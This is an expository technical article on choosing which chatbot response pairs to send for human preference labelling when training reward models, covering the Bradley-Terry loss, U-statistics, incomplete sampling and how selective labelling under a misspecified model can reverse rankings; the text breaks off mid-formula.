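# Choosing which response pairs humans label for reward models, and keeping the result statistically valid

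## Reward models and the cost of preference labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher when people would like the response better. Companies that build AI chatbots train reward models on preference labels, each of which records one person's judgement of the better response in a pair. During later training, the reward model scores responses in place of human raters, and it can score more of them than any team of raters could.

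Preference labels are expensive, and a developer can generate far more pairs of responses than it can pay people to compare. In active selection, an algorithm ranks the candidate pairs by how informative their labels are likely to be and sends only the top-ranked ones to raters. Textbook formulas for estimates and error bars assume typical, independent data, but pairs selected this way are not typical, and many of them have a response in common. Correcting the formulas requires ideas from survey sampling and from the theory of U-statistics, which are averages over all pairs (or larger groups) in a sample.

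### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting chatbots to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the method into stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. Next they collect comparisons between model-written responses and fit a reward model to them. Then they train the language model again to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. Developers ask for comparisons instead of more example answers because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, judging is much easier than writing, and someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of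 two.

The reward model is usually a converted language model. Engineers replace the output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the language model computes internally for that prompt and response (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Training sets the weights.

Raters supply winners and losers, never correct scores, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, builds it up in two steps. Give each response i a positive strength p_i, and suppose that i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Then write each strength as exp(r_i), so that the score r_i can be any number, positive or negative. The probability becomes

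P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score means nothing on its own.

Write d = r_i − r_j, and let y = 1 if the rater prefers response i and y = 0 if the rater prefers j. The logistic loss for the pair is

log(1 + exp(d)) − y d,

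which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose a reward model scores one response 1.2 and the other 0.4. Then d = 0.8, and the predicted chance that the first response wins is σ(0.8), about 0.69. If the rater agrees, the loss is 1.171 − 0.8 = 0.371. If the rater picks the second response, the loss is 1.171. A training step moves d in proportion to y − σ(d), so agreement pushes the two scores apart a little (0.31) and disagreement pulls them together by more than twice as much (0.69).

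The Bradley-Terry formula rests on assumptions about how people judge responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions that produces it. Every response has a fixed true score, each rater perceives that score with a personal error, and the difference between a rater's errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference is Gaussian instead, the curve relating score differences to preference probabilities changes. Real preferences depart from these conditions in more serious ways. Lambert notes that they drift over time, depend on framing, and can be cyclic on complicated questions, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Every working reward model is probably misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preference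 probabilities.

Reward-modelling data sets also have far fewer comparisons per item than the Bradley-Terry model is usually fitted to. A public ranking of chatbots that Sun and colleagues cite used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward-modelling data set typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its score, so the reward model has to infer the score from features that the response shares with others. One label therefore shifts the scores of many responses that no rater saw, and the choice of pairs to label affects all of them.

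Besides its role in RLHF, a trained reward model can be used to filter responses. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot drafts N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. In rejection sampling, developers use the scores to pick responses that become training data. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same logistic loss but replaces the scores with ratios of the chatbot's probabilities, so developers still have to choose which pairs to label.

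### Empirical risk minimisation

Training minimises the average loss over all the labelled pairs. Statisticians know this recipe as empirical risk minimisation: "risk" is their word for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average runs over the data in hand. In symbols, the fitted parameters θ are those that make

(1/n) × (loss on pair 1 + … + loss on pair n)

as small as possible. Take a toy reward model with a single feature, whether the response contains a worked example, and a single weight θ. In each of 100 labelled pairs exactly one response has a worked example, and raters prefer that response 70 times. The average loss is then log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.7θ. It is smallest where σ(θ) = 0.7, which gives θ ≈ 0.85. The fitted weight reproduces the win rate in the data.

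Whether another 100 pairs would give about 0.85 depends on where they come from. The pool is the set of all candidate pairs that a team could send for labelling, and the labelled subset is the part it did send. The team wants to minimise the target risk, which is the expected loss over a stated distribution of pairs, such as the one that produced the pool. If the team picks the labelled subset uniformly at random, then for any fixed θ the average loss over that subset is an unbiased estimate of the average over the pool, and minimising one comes close to minimising the other. This argument no longer holds if the choice depends on the pairs themselves.

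Choosing pairs at random still leaves a complication, because different pairs can share a response. Comparing all K responses to one prompt yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K−1 of them. OpenAI's researchers faced this problem when training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. According to Lambert, they balanced the comparisons within each prompt by dividing the loss by the number of pairs, to prevent overfitting.

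### The active-learning loop

Active learning replaces the random choice with a model's own predictions. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a pipeline that runs in batches of prompts, with five steps to a batch:

1. Thirty openly available language models each write a response to every prompt.
2. The current reward model predicts a score for each response, with a margin of uncertainty. The margin comes from an ensemble of small networks: the more their scores disagree, the wider it is.
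3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty responses to each prompt.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better, and the labelled pair joins the data set.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on everything labelled so far and move on to the next batch.

Thirty responses per prompt make 435 possible pairs, and the main collection has about 60,000 prompts. The pool therefore holds about 26 million pairs, and the loop labels one in 435 of them.

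Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe a more general loop. Each round starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and a budget of c labels, and raters label the c pairs that together score highest under some rule. Every other pair has no chance of being labelled in that round. A common rule, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is to choose the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. If a rule uses the current model's predictions, the labels from early rounds affect which pairs it chooses in later rounds, so the accumulated data are not independent draws from any distribution.

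### What a label costs

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of a single piece of human preference data at about $1 or higher, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $1 each, near the bottom of that range, labels for all 26 million pairs would cost $26 million. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison for annotators' labour alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents an open family of reward models, reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 trained annotators spending from ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. These figures probably don't cover the same overheads, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than any single figure.

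Even cheap labels can take a long time to collect. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months. According to Lambert, a small contract with an outside vendor costs about $500,000 and might span six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Stockpiling labels helps little, because preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

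AI judges now supply some of the labels. Lambert estimates that a language model can compare two responses for less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* reports 1.0 cent per pair for a helpfulness data set and 1.9 cents for a summarisation one, including generating the responses. At those prices, human labels cost roughly 70 to 150 times as much. Melikidze and colleagues used an AI judge for every label in their experiments. The Skywork team put fewer than 500,000 pairs through full human verification and curated tens of millions automatically. The leading companies do not disclose how they divide the work between humans and AI, though Lambert writes that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

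Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias. For example, language models tend to prefer their own responses, and more labels from the same model would not correct that preference. Some teams therefore send the difficult pairs to people and leave the rest to AI. Another option is to have a model predict the label of every pair and use human labels to correct the predictions. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* that estimates built on uncorrected predictions are generally biased, so the correction is essential.

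### A good test score and a valid estimate

A developer can use a set of labels to train a reward model that predicts well on held-out pairs or a public benchmark, or to estimate a specific quantity and report its uncertainty accurately. In the toy example above, if the 100 pairs are a random and independent sample, the estimated weight on worked examples is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3. Wang and colleagues distinguish active learning, which chooses labels to improve prediction, from active inference, which chooses them so that the confidence intervals remain valid.

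A procedure is valid if its estimate converges to the minimiser of the target risk and its confidence intervals cover that minimiser at the stated rate. If a team repeated the procedure many times with fresh pairs and fresh labels, about 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals should contain the minimiser. Wang and colleagues state the coverage condition as a limit as the sample grows, so it applies only to large samples. A procedure can be valid even if the model is misspecified. In that case there are no true weights to find, and the minimiser is the best approximation, as measured by the loss, for the stated distribution of pairs.

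A random sample of 100 pairs can give a valid interval but a useless reward model, and a useful reward model can come from data that gives no valid interval. With one of their selection rules, Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model that gained 0.339 over its starting point on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 0.278 with randomly chosen pairs. That is a good reason to prefer the selected pairs, but it doesn't provide an error bar for any preference probability. Some uses don't need one. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick good responses only has to rank them correctly, so its scores can be any increasing function of the true ones.

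Test accuracy is weaker assurance than it seems, however. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately care about the chatbot, not the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain how a reward model can test well and still produce a poor chatbot. Training against the reward model pushes the chatbot towards responses that were rare or absent in the labelled data, including ones that the reward model overrates. A valid accuracy estimate doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only the stated distribution, and the chatbot's responses now come from a different one.

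Selecting pairs can bring the two aims into conflict. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 pairs. In 8,000 of them, one response is plainly better, the current reward model scores it higher, and raters pick it 95% of the time. The other 2,000 are close calls, in which raters prefer the response the reward model scores higher 52% of the time. The team can afford 1,000 labels and spends them all on close calls. This is a sensible way to learn because easy pairs are less informative. Shen and colleagues compare them to a chess match between a champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. But raters agree with the reward model on only about 520 of the labeled pairs, whereas they would agree on about 864 of 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the pool. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the label noise is independent, the same weights apply to close calls and easy pairs,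 and enough varied close calls will lead to the correct weights. If the model is misspecified, the weights that best fit the close calls generally differ from those that best fit the pool.

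## When a pairwise training loss is a U-statistic

If raters compared every pair in a set of N responses, the training loss would average N(N−1)/2 terms, far more than N, and different terms would often share a response. Wassily Hoeffding worked out the theory of such averages in 1948 and called them U-statistics, with U for "unbiased".

### Averages over all pairs

Let Z_1, …, Z_N be independent draws from one distribution, and let h be a function of two items that gives the same value in either order. The U-statistic of order 2 is

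U = 2/(N(N−1)) × Σ_{i<j} h(Z_i, Z_j),

which is the plain average of h over all the pairs. Statisticians call h the kernel.

With the kernel h(a, b) = (a − b)²/2, the six pairs drawn from the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8 give 4.5, 18, 24.5, 4.5, 8 and 0.5. These add up to 60, so their average, U, is 10. The sample variance is also 10, because the squared distances from the mean of 5 are 16, 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 30, and 30 divided by 3 is 10. Other kernels give other familiar quantities. For example, Wang and colleagues use |a − b| to measure income inequality.

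The kernel becomes a training loss when it depends on the model's parameters θ, so that h(Z_i, Z_j) is the loss ℓ(θ; Z_i, Z_j) on a pair. For any fixed θ, the average loss over all pairs is a U-statistic. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026) state in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* that no other unbiased estimate of the expected pairwise loss has a smaller variance. They list ranking, clustering and similarity learning among the problems that lead to such a loss.

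### Hoeffding's decomposition

A thousand items make 499,500 pairs, but they don't give the precision of 499,500 independent measurements. Hoeffding's decomposition explains why. Let m be the expected value of h over two random items. Let h₁(z) be the expected value of h when one item is held at z and the other is random. This function h₁ is the first-order projection. The U-statistic then splits exactly into

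U = m + (2/N) × Σ_i [h₁(Z_i) − m] + R,

where R averages, over all pairs, whatever part of h(Z_i, Z_j) the two separate projections leave unexplained.

Suppose the four numbers above came from a population with mean 4 and variance 9. For this kernel, m is the variance, 9, and h₁(z) = ((z − 4)² + 9)/2. The projections of 1, 4, 7 and 8 are 9, 4.5, 9 and 12.5, which differ from m by 0, −4.5, 0 and 3.5. These differences sum to −1, so the middle term is (2/4) × (−1) = −0.5. The remainder is 1.5, and the three terms sum to U = 9 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 10.

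The middle term is an ordinary average of N independent quantities, so its typical size shrinks like 1/√N. The remainder averages about N²/2 uncorrelated terms, so it shrinks like 1/N. With four numbers, the remainder is larger than the middle term. With 10,000 items, it is smaller by a factor of roughly 100, unless the projection is constant (the degenerate case) and the middle term is zero. The extra pairs therefore mostly reduce the remainder, which was already small. An unusual item has an unusual projection, and its N−1 pairs all share that deviation, so averaging over them doesn't cancel it.

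The difference is large. For 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, the sample variance has a standard error of about 0.045. Treating the 499,500 pairs of draws as independent would give 0.002.

Overlapping pairs do not harm the estimate itself, though. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2025) handles the overlap with a standard regrouping. Four numbers can be split into two separate pairs in three ways. For 1, 4, 7 and 8, the three splits give average values of h of 2.5, 13 and 14.5, and the mean of these is again 10. In the same way, any order-2 U-statistic is an average of many simpler averages, each over about N/2 pairs with no item in common. It is therefore at least as precise as an average over that many independent pairs.

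### Ranking by minimising a U-statistic

Training uses the loss to choose among many parameter settings, so the estimated loss has to be accurate for all of them at once. Otherwise the minimiser may be the setting whose loss the data underestimate most. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, analysed how well this minimisation works for ranking. Each item has observed features X and a numerical quality Y, such as a document's relevance to a search. A ranking rule uses the features of two items to predict which has the higher quality. Its risk is the chance of a wrong prediction on a random pair. The natural estimate of this risk is the share of training pairs that the rule puts in the wrong order, which is a U-statistic.

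They proved that the rule with the fewest misordered pairs has a risk close to that of the best rule in its class. The gap is at most of order √(V/n), where n is the number of items and V (the VC dimension) measures how rich the class of rules is. They also noted that this bound is weak, because it would hold just as well for someone who split the items into n/2 separate pairs and discarded the other pairs.

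A sharper analysis shows what the other pairs are good for. The key assumption concerns the first-order projection of the excess loss, meaning a rule's loss minus the loss of the best possible rule. Its variance must fall as the rule approaches the best one, at a speed that an exponent α between 0 and 1 describes. The bound then contains a term of order

(V log(n) / n)^(1/(2−α)).

At α = 0 the bound is no better than before, and near α = 1 it is close to 1/n. With 10,000 items and constants ignored, the bound falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001 over that range. If each item is either good or bad, any α below 1 is available as long as the chance of being good is spread smoothly across items, without clustering at particular values. If only separate pairs are used, the parallel argument requires any two different items to differ in that chance by at least some fixed amount, which is rarely realistic.

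The faster bound also includes twice the distance between the best rule in the class and the best rule of any kind, though the factor of two can be replaced by any number above 1. If the class is a poor fit, that distance dominates the bound and the fast term hardly matters. Reward models are probably misspecified, so expecting the fast rate from them would be optimistic.

Counting misordered pairs is awkward to minimise directly, so Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis also studied smoother substitutes, including the logistic loss. If a rule's logistic risk exceeds its minimum by a small amount, its misordering risk exceeds its own minimum by at most a constant times the square root of that amount. Their theory therefore covers the loss function that reward models use. It doesn't cover the data in the same way, because each quality Y belongs to an item, so measuring the quality of n items determines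 the outcome of every comparison among them. Preference labels don't work this way, and the raters' choice of comparisons also matters.

### Three ways to lay out the comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + exp(d)) − y d, qualifies as a kernel because it is symmetric in the two responses. Swapping them changes the sign of the score difference d and turns y into 1 − y, which leaves the loss unchanged. Whether Bradley-Terry training minimises a U-statistic also depends on which responses the raters compare.

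In the most common arrangement, a developer samples two new responses to each prompt and a rater compares them, so each response appears in only one pair. The two responses share a prompt, but the resulting dependence affects only one term of the loss. If the prompts are independent, the loss is an ordinary average of independent terms. Standard theory for logistic regression then applies, and the theory of U-statistics isn't needed.

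Other developers sample K responses to each of M prompts and compare all the responses to the same prompt. Write Z_{p,i} for the i-th response to prompt p. The loss is

(1/M) × Σ_p [ 2/(K(K−1)) × Σ_{i<j} ℓ(θ; Z_{p,i}, Z_{p,j}) ].

The expression in square brackets is a U-statistic if the K responses are independent draws from one language model. The outer average is an ordinary mean over M independent prompts. A larger K makes each bracket less noisy but doesn't reduce the variation between prompts, so the standard error still shrinks only as 1/√M. To get error bars, one can compute the average loss gradient for each prompt and treat those M averages as the data.

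The factor 2/(K(K−1)), the same one used in InstructGPT, also affects what the training estimates. Without it, a prompt with ten responses would contribute 45 terms and a prompt with four only six, so the target risk would give more weight to prompts with more responses.

In ActiveUltraFeedback, the responses to a prompt come from different language models, not from one distribution, so the average loss over a prompt's pairs isn't a U-statistic in the textbook sense. The terms in the average over prompts are still independent, which is enough for the usual error bars on the loss over the full pool.

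### Comparisons across prompts

Raters can also compare responses to different prompts. For example, a rater might judge whether a summary of a news article does its job better than an answer to a cooking question does. Shen and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model in this general form, where the two responses can have different prompts. The formula uses only the two responses' scores, so the prompts don't have to match. Sun and colleagues point out that the original Bradley-Terry setting had no such restriction either, since any two players can meet in a match.

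Sun and colleagues also argue for comparing responses across prompts. They assume that a rater is more likely to pick the truly better response when the true scores are further apart. Scores tend to differ more between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt, because some prompts get better answers than others. Raters should therefore label a larger share of cross-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove this for score distributions that are symmetric with a single peak, under assumptions about how accuracy rises with the gap. For normally distributed scores, they calculate that doubling the spread can raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%.

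The proof assumes that, for a given gap, raters judge a summary against a recipe as reliably as they judge two summaries, which seems doubtful. A correct label may also be uninformative, since a reward model learns little from very unequal pairs.

Only cross-prompt comparisons give direct evidence of whether the answers to one prompt are better overall than the answers to another, because a constant added to the scores of all the responses to one prompt cancels out of every comparison within that prompt. Developers need this evidence if they use scores to filter training data across prompts, but not for best-of-N sampling, which only ranks responses to the same prompt.

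If every response had its own prompt and all pairs were eligible, the average loss would be a standard U-statistic with N independent items. Responses to the same prompt form a cluster and are not independent. The standard theory still applies if we treat a prompt and its K responses as one item. The kernel for two such items is the average of the K² comparisons between their responses. The number of independent items is then M, the number of prompts, so the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, not 1/√(MK).

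The number of pairs grows at very different rates under the three arrangements. With 500 prompts and 10 responses to each, there are 45 × 500 = 22,500 pairs if both responses must answer the same prompt, but 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 if any two responses can be paired.

| Comparisons for 500 prompts | Responses | Pairs | Form of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh pair per prompt | 1,000 | 500 | Ordinary average |
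| All pairs within each prompt | 5,000 | 22,500 | Average of 500 small U-statistics |
| All pairs, within and across prompts | 5,000 | 12,497,500 | U-statistic with 500 clusters |

Only 0.18% of the 12.5 million pairs compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer who minimises the average loss over all pairs is training almost entirely on comparisons across prompts. If the model is misspecified, the resulting weights can differ from those that best fit the comparisons within prompts.

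### Labelling only some of the pairs

At $1 per label, all the pairs in this example would cost about $12.5 million. A developer has to settle for some of them, and the average over a subset of pairs is an incomplete U-statistic, which Gunnar Blom introduced in 1976. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, analyse the simplest version, in which a computer draws B pairs at random, with replacement, from all the possible pairs. The estimate stays unbiased, and its variance is

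(1 − 1/B) × Var(U) + (1/B) × Var(h),

where U is the complete U-statistic and Var(h) is the variance of the kernel on a single random pair.

An incomplete U-statistic can be almost as precise as the complete one. For the sample variance of 1,000 normal draws, all 499,500 pairs give a standard error of 0.045, a random 10,000 pairs (about 2%) give 0.047, and a random 1,000 give 0.063. Beyond a few times N pairs, where N is the number of items, the number of items limits the precision and more pairs barely improve it.

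Clémençon, Bellet and Colin proved a matching result for training. If B grows in proportion to the number of items n, their bound on the excess risk shrinks at the same rate as with all the pairs, √(log(n)/n). The same number of pairs is much less effective if the developer picks about √n items and uses every pair among them, because most of the items are then left out. They tested this on a task in which a model learns a distance between data points, with 50,000 synthetic training points. With 1,225 random pairs, the learned distance came within 5% of the best achievable risk. When they used every pair among a random subset of points, they needed more than 80 points, or over 3,160 pairs, to do as well.

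They wanted to save computing time and already had every label. The same calculation applies to a labelling budget, because an unlabelled pair is also left out of the average. The calculation assumes that pairs are drawn without regard to their contents, which is not true of active selection. Davy and colleagues extend the result to draws in which some pairs are more likely to be selected than others. They divide each sampled loss by the pair's probability of selection, and a number of pairs proportional to N is still enough for the 1/√N rate.

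A purely random draw may not suit a reward model. Of 5,000 pairs drawn from the 12.5 million above, about nine would compare two responses to the same prompt. A developer who cares about comparisons within prompts should draw directly from the 22,500 pairs that share a prompt.

### Noise that belongs to the pair

In the textbook definition of a U-statistic, the two items completely determine the value of h(Z_i, Z_j). This definition does not account for preference labels, which can differ between two raters who look at the same pair of responses.

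The extended form adds a separate random quantity for each pair:

U = 2/(N(N−1)) × Σ_{i<j} h(Z_i, Z_j; ε_ij),

where the ε_ij are independent of one another and of the items. Zhang (2021), in *Berry–Esseen Bounds for Generalized U Statistics*, studies averages of this form, whose large-sample behaviour Janson and Nowicki had described in 1991. One of Zhang's applications is a random network in which two points are connected if ε_ij, a random number between 0 and 1, falls below a value that depends on both points. Preference labels fit the same construction. Let P_ij be the true probability that raters prefer response i to response j, and set y_ij = 1 if ε_ij is at most P_ij.

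With the logistic loss, the effect of the noise is easy to isolate. The loss on a pair equals

[log(1 + exp(d_ij)) − P_ij d_ij] − (y_ij − P_ij) d_ij.

The part in square brackets depends only on the two responses, so the textbook theory covers it. The last part is noise with mean zero for any given pair of responses. If raters labelled every pair, the average of these roughly N²/2 independent noise terms would shrink like 1/N, as fast as Hoeffding's remainder. By Zhang's theorem, the overall average is then still approximately normal, with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√N, provided the first-order projection is not constant.

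Real budgets are much closer to N labels than to N²/2. With about N labels, the noise shrinks only as 1/√N and matters as much as the variation between responses. An error-bar formula that assumes every pair is labeled leaves out this noise.

The extended form also assumes that each pair has its own independent noise. Whether this holds depends on who labels the pairs. Suppose one rater compares all 45 pairs among ten responses, and the rater's error in perceiving each response's score stays the same throughout. The perceived scores then determine every label, as the quality Y does in the ranking problem of Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis. The pairs have no noise of their own, and the 45 labels contain no more information than one ranking of the ten responses. If a different rater judges each pair, the errors are independent and the extended form is right.

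Most labelling projects probably fall in between. Skywork's small group of annotators, for example, must have averaged thousands of pairs each. Developers who want accurate error bars should record which rater produced each label, because they may not be able to tell from the comparisons alone which errors came from the same person.

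## How selecting pairs changes what the reward model learns

Selecting pairs doesn't change the scores that training converges to if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but it can change them enough to reverse a ranking if the model is misspecified.

### If the Bradley-Terry model is right

Unweighted training on selected pairs converges to the true scores under four conditions:

1. Some setting θ* of the reward model's parameters gives the true preference probability for every pair.
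2. The selection rule uses only what the team knows before the label arrives, such as the responses, their current scores and any earlier labels.
3. The noise in each label is independent of the noise in the others.
4. The selected pairs are varied enough that no other setting fits them equally well.

For a pair with true preference probability P, the expected logistic loss is

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d)),

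which is smallest when σ(d) = P. The setting θ* achieves this for every pair at once. Selection only changes how often each pair's term enters the total. If every term is smallest at θ*, so is the total, however the team spreads its labels.

The likelihood leads to the same conclusion even when the rule reacts to earlier labels. The probability of everything the team records is a product, and each label t contributes two factors:

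(chance that the rule picks pair t, given the earlier record) × (chance of label y_t, given pair t and θ).

A selection rule may use the current estimate of θ, but that estimate is computed from the earlier record. The unknown θ appears only in the second factor, so maximising the product gives the same estimate of θ as ignoring the selection rule. Statisticians call this kind of selection ignorable.

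Selection is no longer ignorable if it depends on the label itself. Suppose raters prefer one response 70% of the time, and the current reward model also scores it higher. A quality check throws out half of the labels that contradict the reward model. Of every 100 labels, 85 remain, and 70 of those favor the response, so it appears to win 82% of the time. The fitted score gap rises from 0.85 to 1.54, and collecting more labels under the same check won't reduce it.

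Labelled pairs need to be varied. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a correct Bradley-Terry model recovers the true preference probabilities, but only on the kinds of pairs that the data cover. They measure coverage by connectivity. For any two candidate reward models, they divide the difference between the models' score gaps on the labelled pairs by the difference between their scores on the responses of interest. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is close to zero, two reward models can disagree about the responses of interest and still have almost the same score gaps on the labelled pairs. In the paper's simulations, accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, and sampling only very easy or very hard opponents lowered connectivity.

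Reweighting the labels to match the pool is unnecessary under these conditions and usually reduces precision. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of two kinds of pair, and a team puts 90% of its 1,000 labels on one kind. To match the pool, the team would weight those labels by 0.56 and the others by 5. If every label is equally informative about the parameter of interest, the weighted estimate is only as precise as an unweighted estimate from 360 labels.

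### If the model is wrong

Suppose raters comparing three responses to one prompt prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.55. If Bradley-Terry held, the first two probabilities would imply that A beats C 94% of the time, and the scores would be 1.39, 0 and −1.39 however the labels were split among the pairs. But A beats C only 45% of the time, so no scores fit all three pairs.

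Training still produces scores. Only differences matter, so set B to 0. By symmetry, A then gets some score s and C gets −s. Let w be the share of labels on A against B, and also the share on B against C, and let v be the share on A against C. The expected loss is smallest where

w × (0.8 − σ(s)) + v × (0.45 − σ(2s)) = 0.

When each pair gets a third of the labels, this becomes σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.25, which gives s ≈ 0.34 and the ranking A, B, C.

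Now suppose the team favours close calls. The closest pair is A and C, so it gets 90% of the labels and the other two get 5% each. The equation becomes 0.05σ(s) + 0.9σ(2s) = 0.445, which gives s ≈ −0.065. The ranking is now C, B, A.

| Split of labels | A | B | C | Expected loss, equal mix | Expected loss, 90% on A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third on each pair | 0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.665 | 0.767 |
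| 90% on A and C | −0.065 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| No training, all scores equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Each set of scores is the best available for the mix of pairs that produced it, but on the equal mix, the scores from the selected labels are worse than no training. The ranking reverses because the mix changes the raw win rates. Under the equal mix, A wins 62.5% of its comparisons and C wins 37.5%. Under the selected mix, A is mostly compared with C, which tends to beat it, so A wins 47% and C wins 53%. The ranking reverses once more than 75% of the labels compare A with C. Collecting a million labels with the same 90% share would give the same reversed ranking with a very narrow error bar. Weighting each label by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability would restore the original order.

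Pukdee and colleagues prove the general version, that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so selecting pairs changes the weights. In a simulation, they altered a set of true preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. Scores fitted to 131,072 comparisons came about equally close to those best-fitting scores in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points with the original preferences and 6.6 with the altered ones.

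Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that suitable scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. The log-odds of a probability P are log(P/(1 − P)). In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1.39 + 1.39 + 0.20 ≈ 2.97, which is far from zero, so no suitable scores exist.

A set of preferences can fail this test even if the majorities don't form a cycle. In an example of Xing's, A beats B and A beats C with probability 0.60 each, while B beats C with probability 0.88. The majorities all agree with the order A, B, C. But with equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first because it beats C so often. A ranks first again if the pair A and B receives more than about 42% of the labels and the rest are split evenly between the other two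 pairs. Uneven selection can therefore improve or distort a ranking, and a team can't tell which from the fitted scores alone.

### How far real preferences depart from the model

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two kinds of misspecification. Real preferences may not follow the logistic formula no matter what scores are assigned, as in the example above. Or true scores may exist but be too complicated for the reward model to represent. A reward model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features could easily have the second problem, even if raters followed Bradley-Terry perfectly.

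The largest test of the formula itself uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Arena's ranking gives each model one Bradley-Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They modelled the log-odds of a win as k times the score gap, fixing k at 1 for unrelated models and estimating it for related ones. Bradley-Terry implies that k is 1 for every pair, but the estimates were 1.37 for two versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for two sizes from one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19).

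Votes between closely related models are therefore more lopsided than the scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. A newer and much smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The pattern also held across changes in the treatment of ties, the mix of prompts and the timing of votes.

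Correlated errors are one possible explanation. Bradley-Terry assumes that the difference between a rater's errors on two responses has the same spread for every pair. But two nearly identical responses share most of their quirks, so the rater's errors on them largely cancel and the rater picks the better one more reliably. Bakshi and colleagues show that this explanation fits the pattern but can't confirm that it is the cause.

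The practical effect on Arena is small. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% to 76%, but a predicted 55% only to 57%. Correcting for it leaves the ranking almost unchanged because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. If a team's selection rule favoured near-copies, such pairs would dominate the data and the effect on the ranking could be larger.

It's unclear how much of this applies to reward models. Arena scores a language model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs written by the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but it fell to 1.02 when only the training portion of the data was used, and they consider the test inconclusive.

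### Differences that raters fail to notice

Xing's theory offers a different reason for the formula to fail. Raters have limited attention, and some differences take more of it to detect than others. A factual error deep in a long answer is harder to spot than broken formatting. In this theory, the log-odds of a preference are

η + β × Δ,

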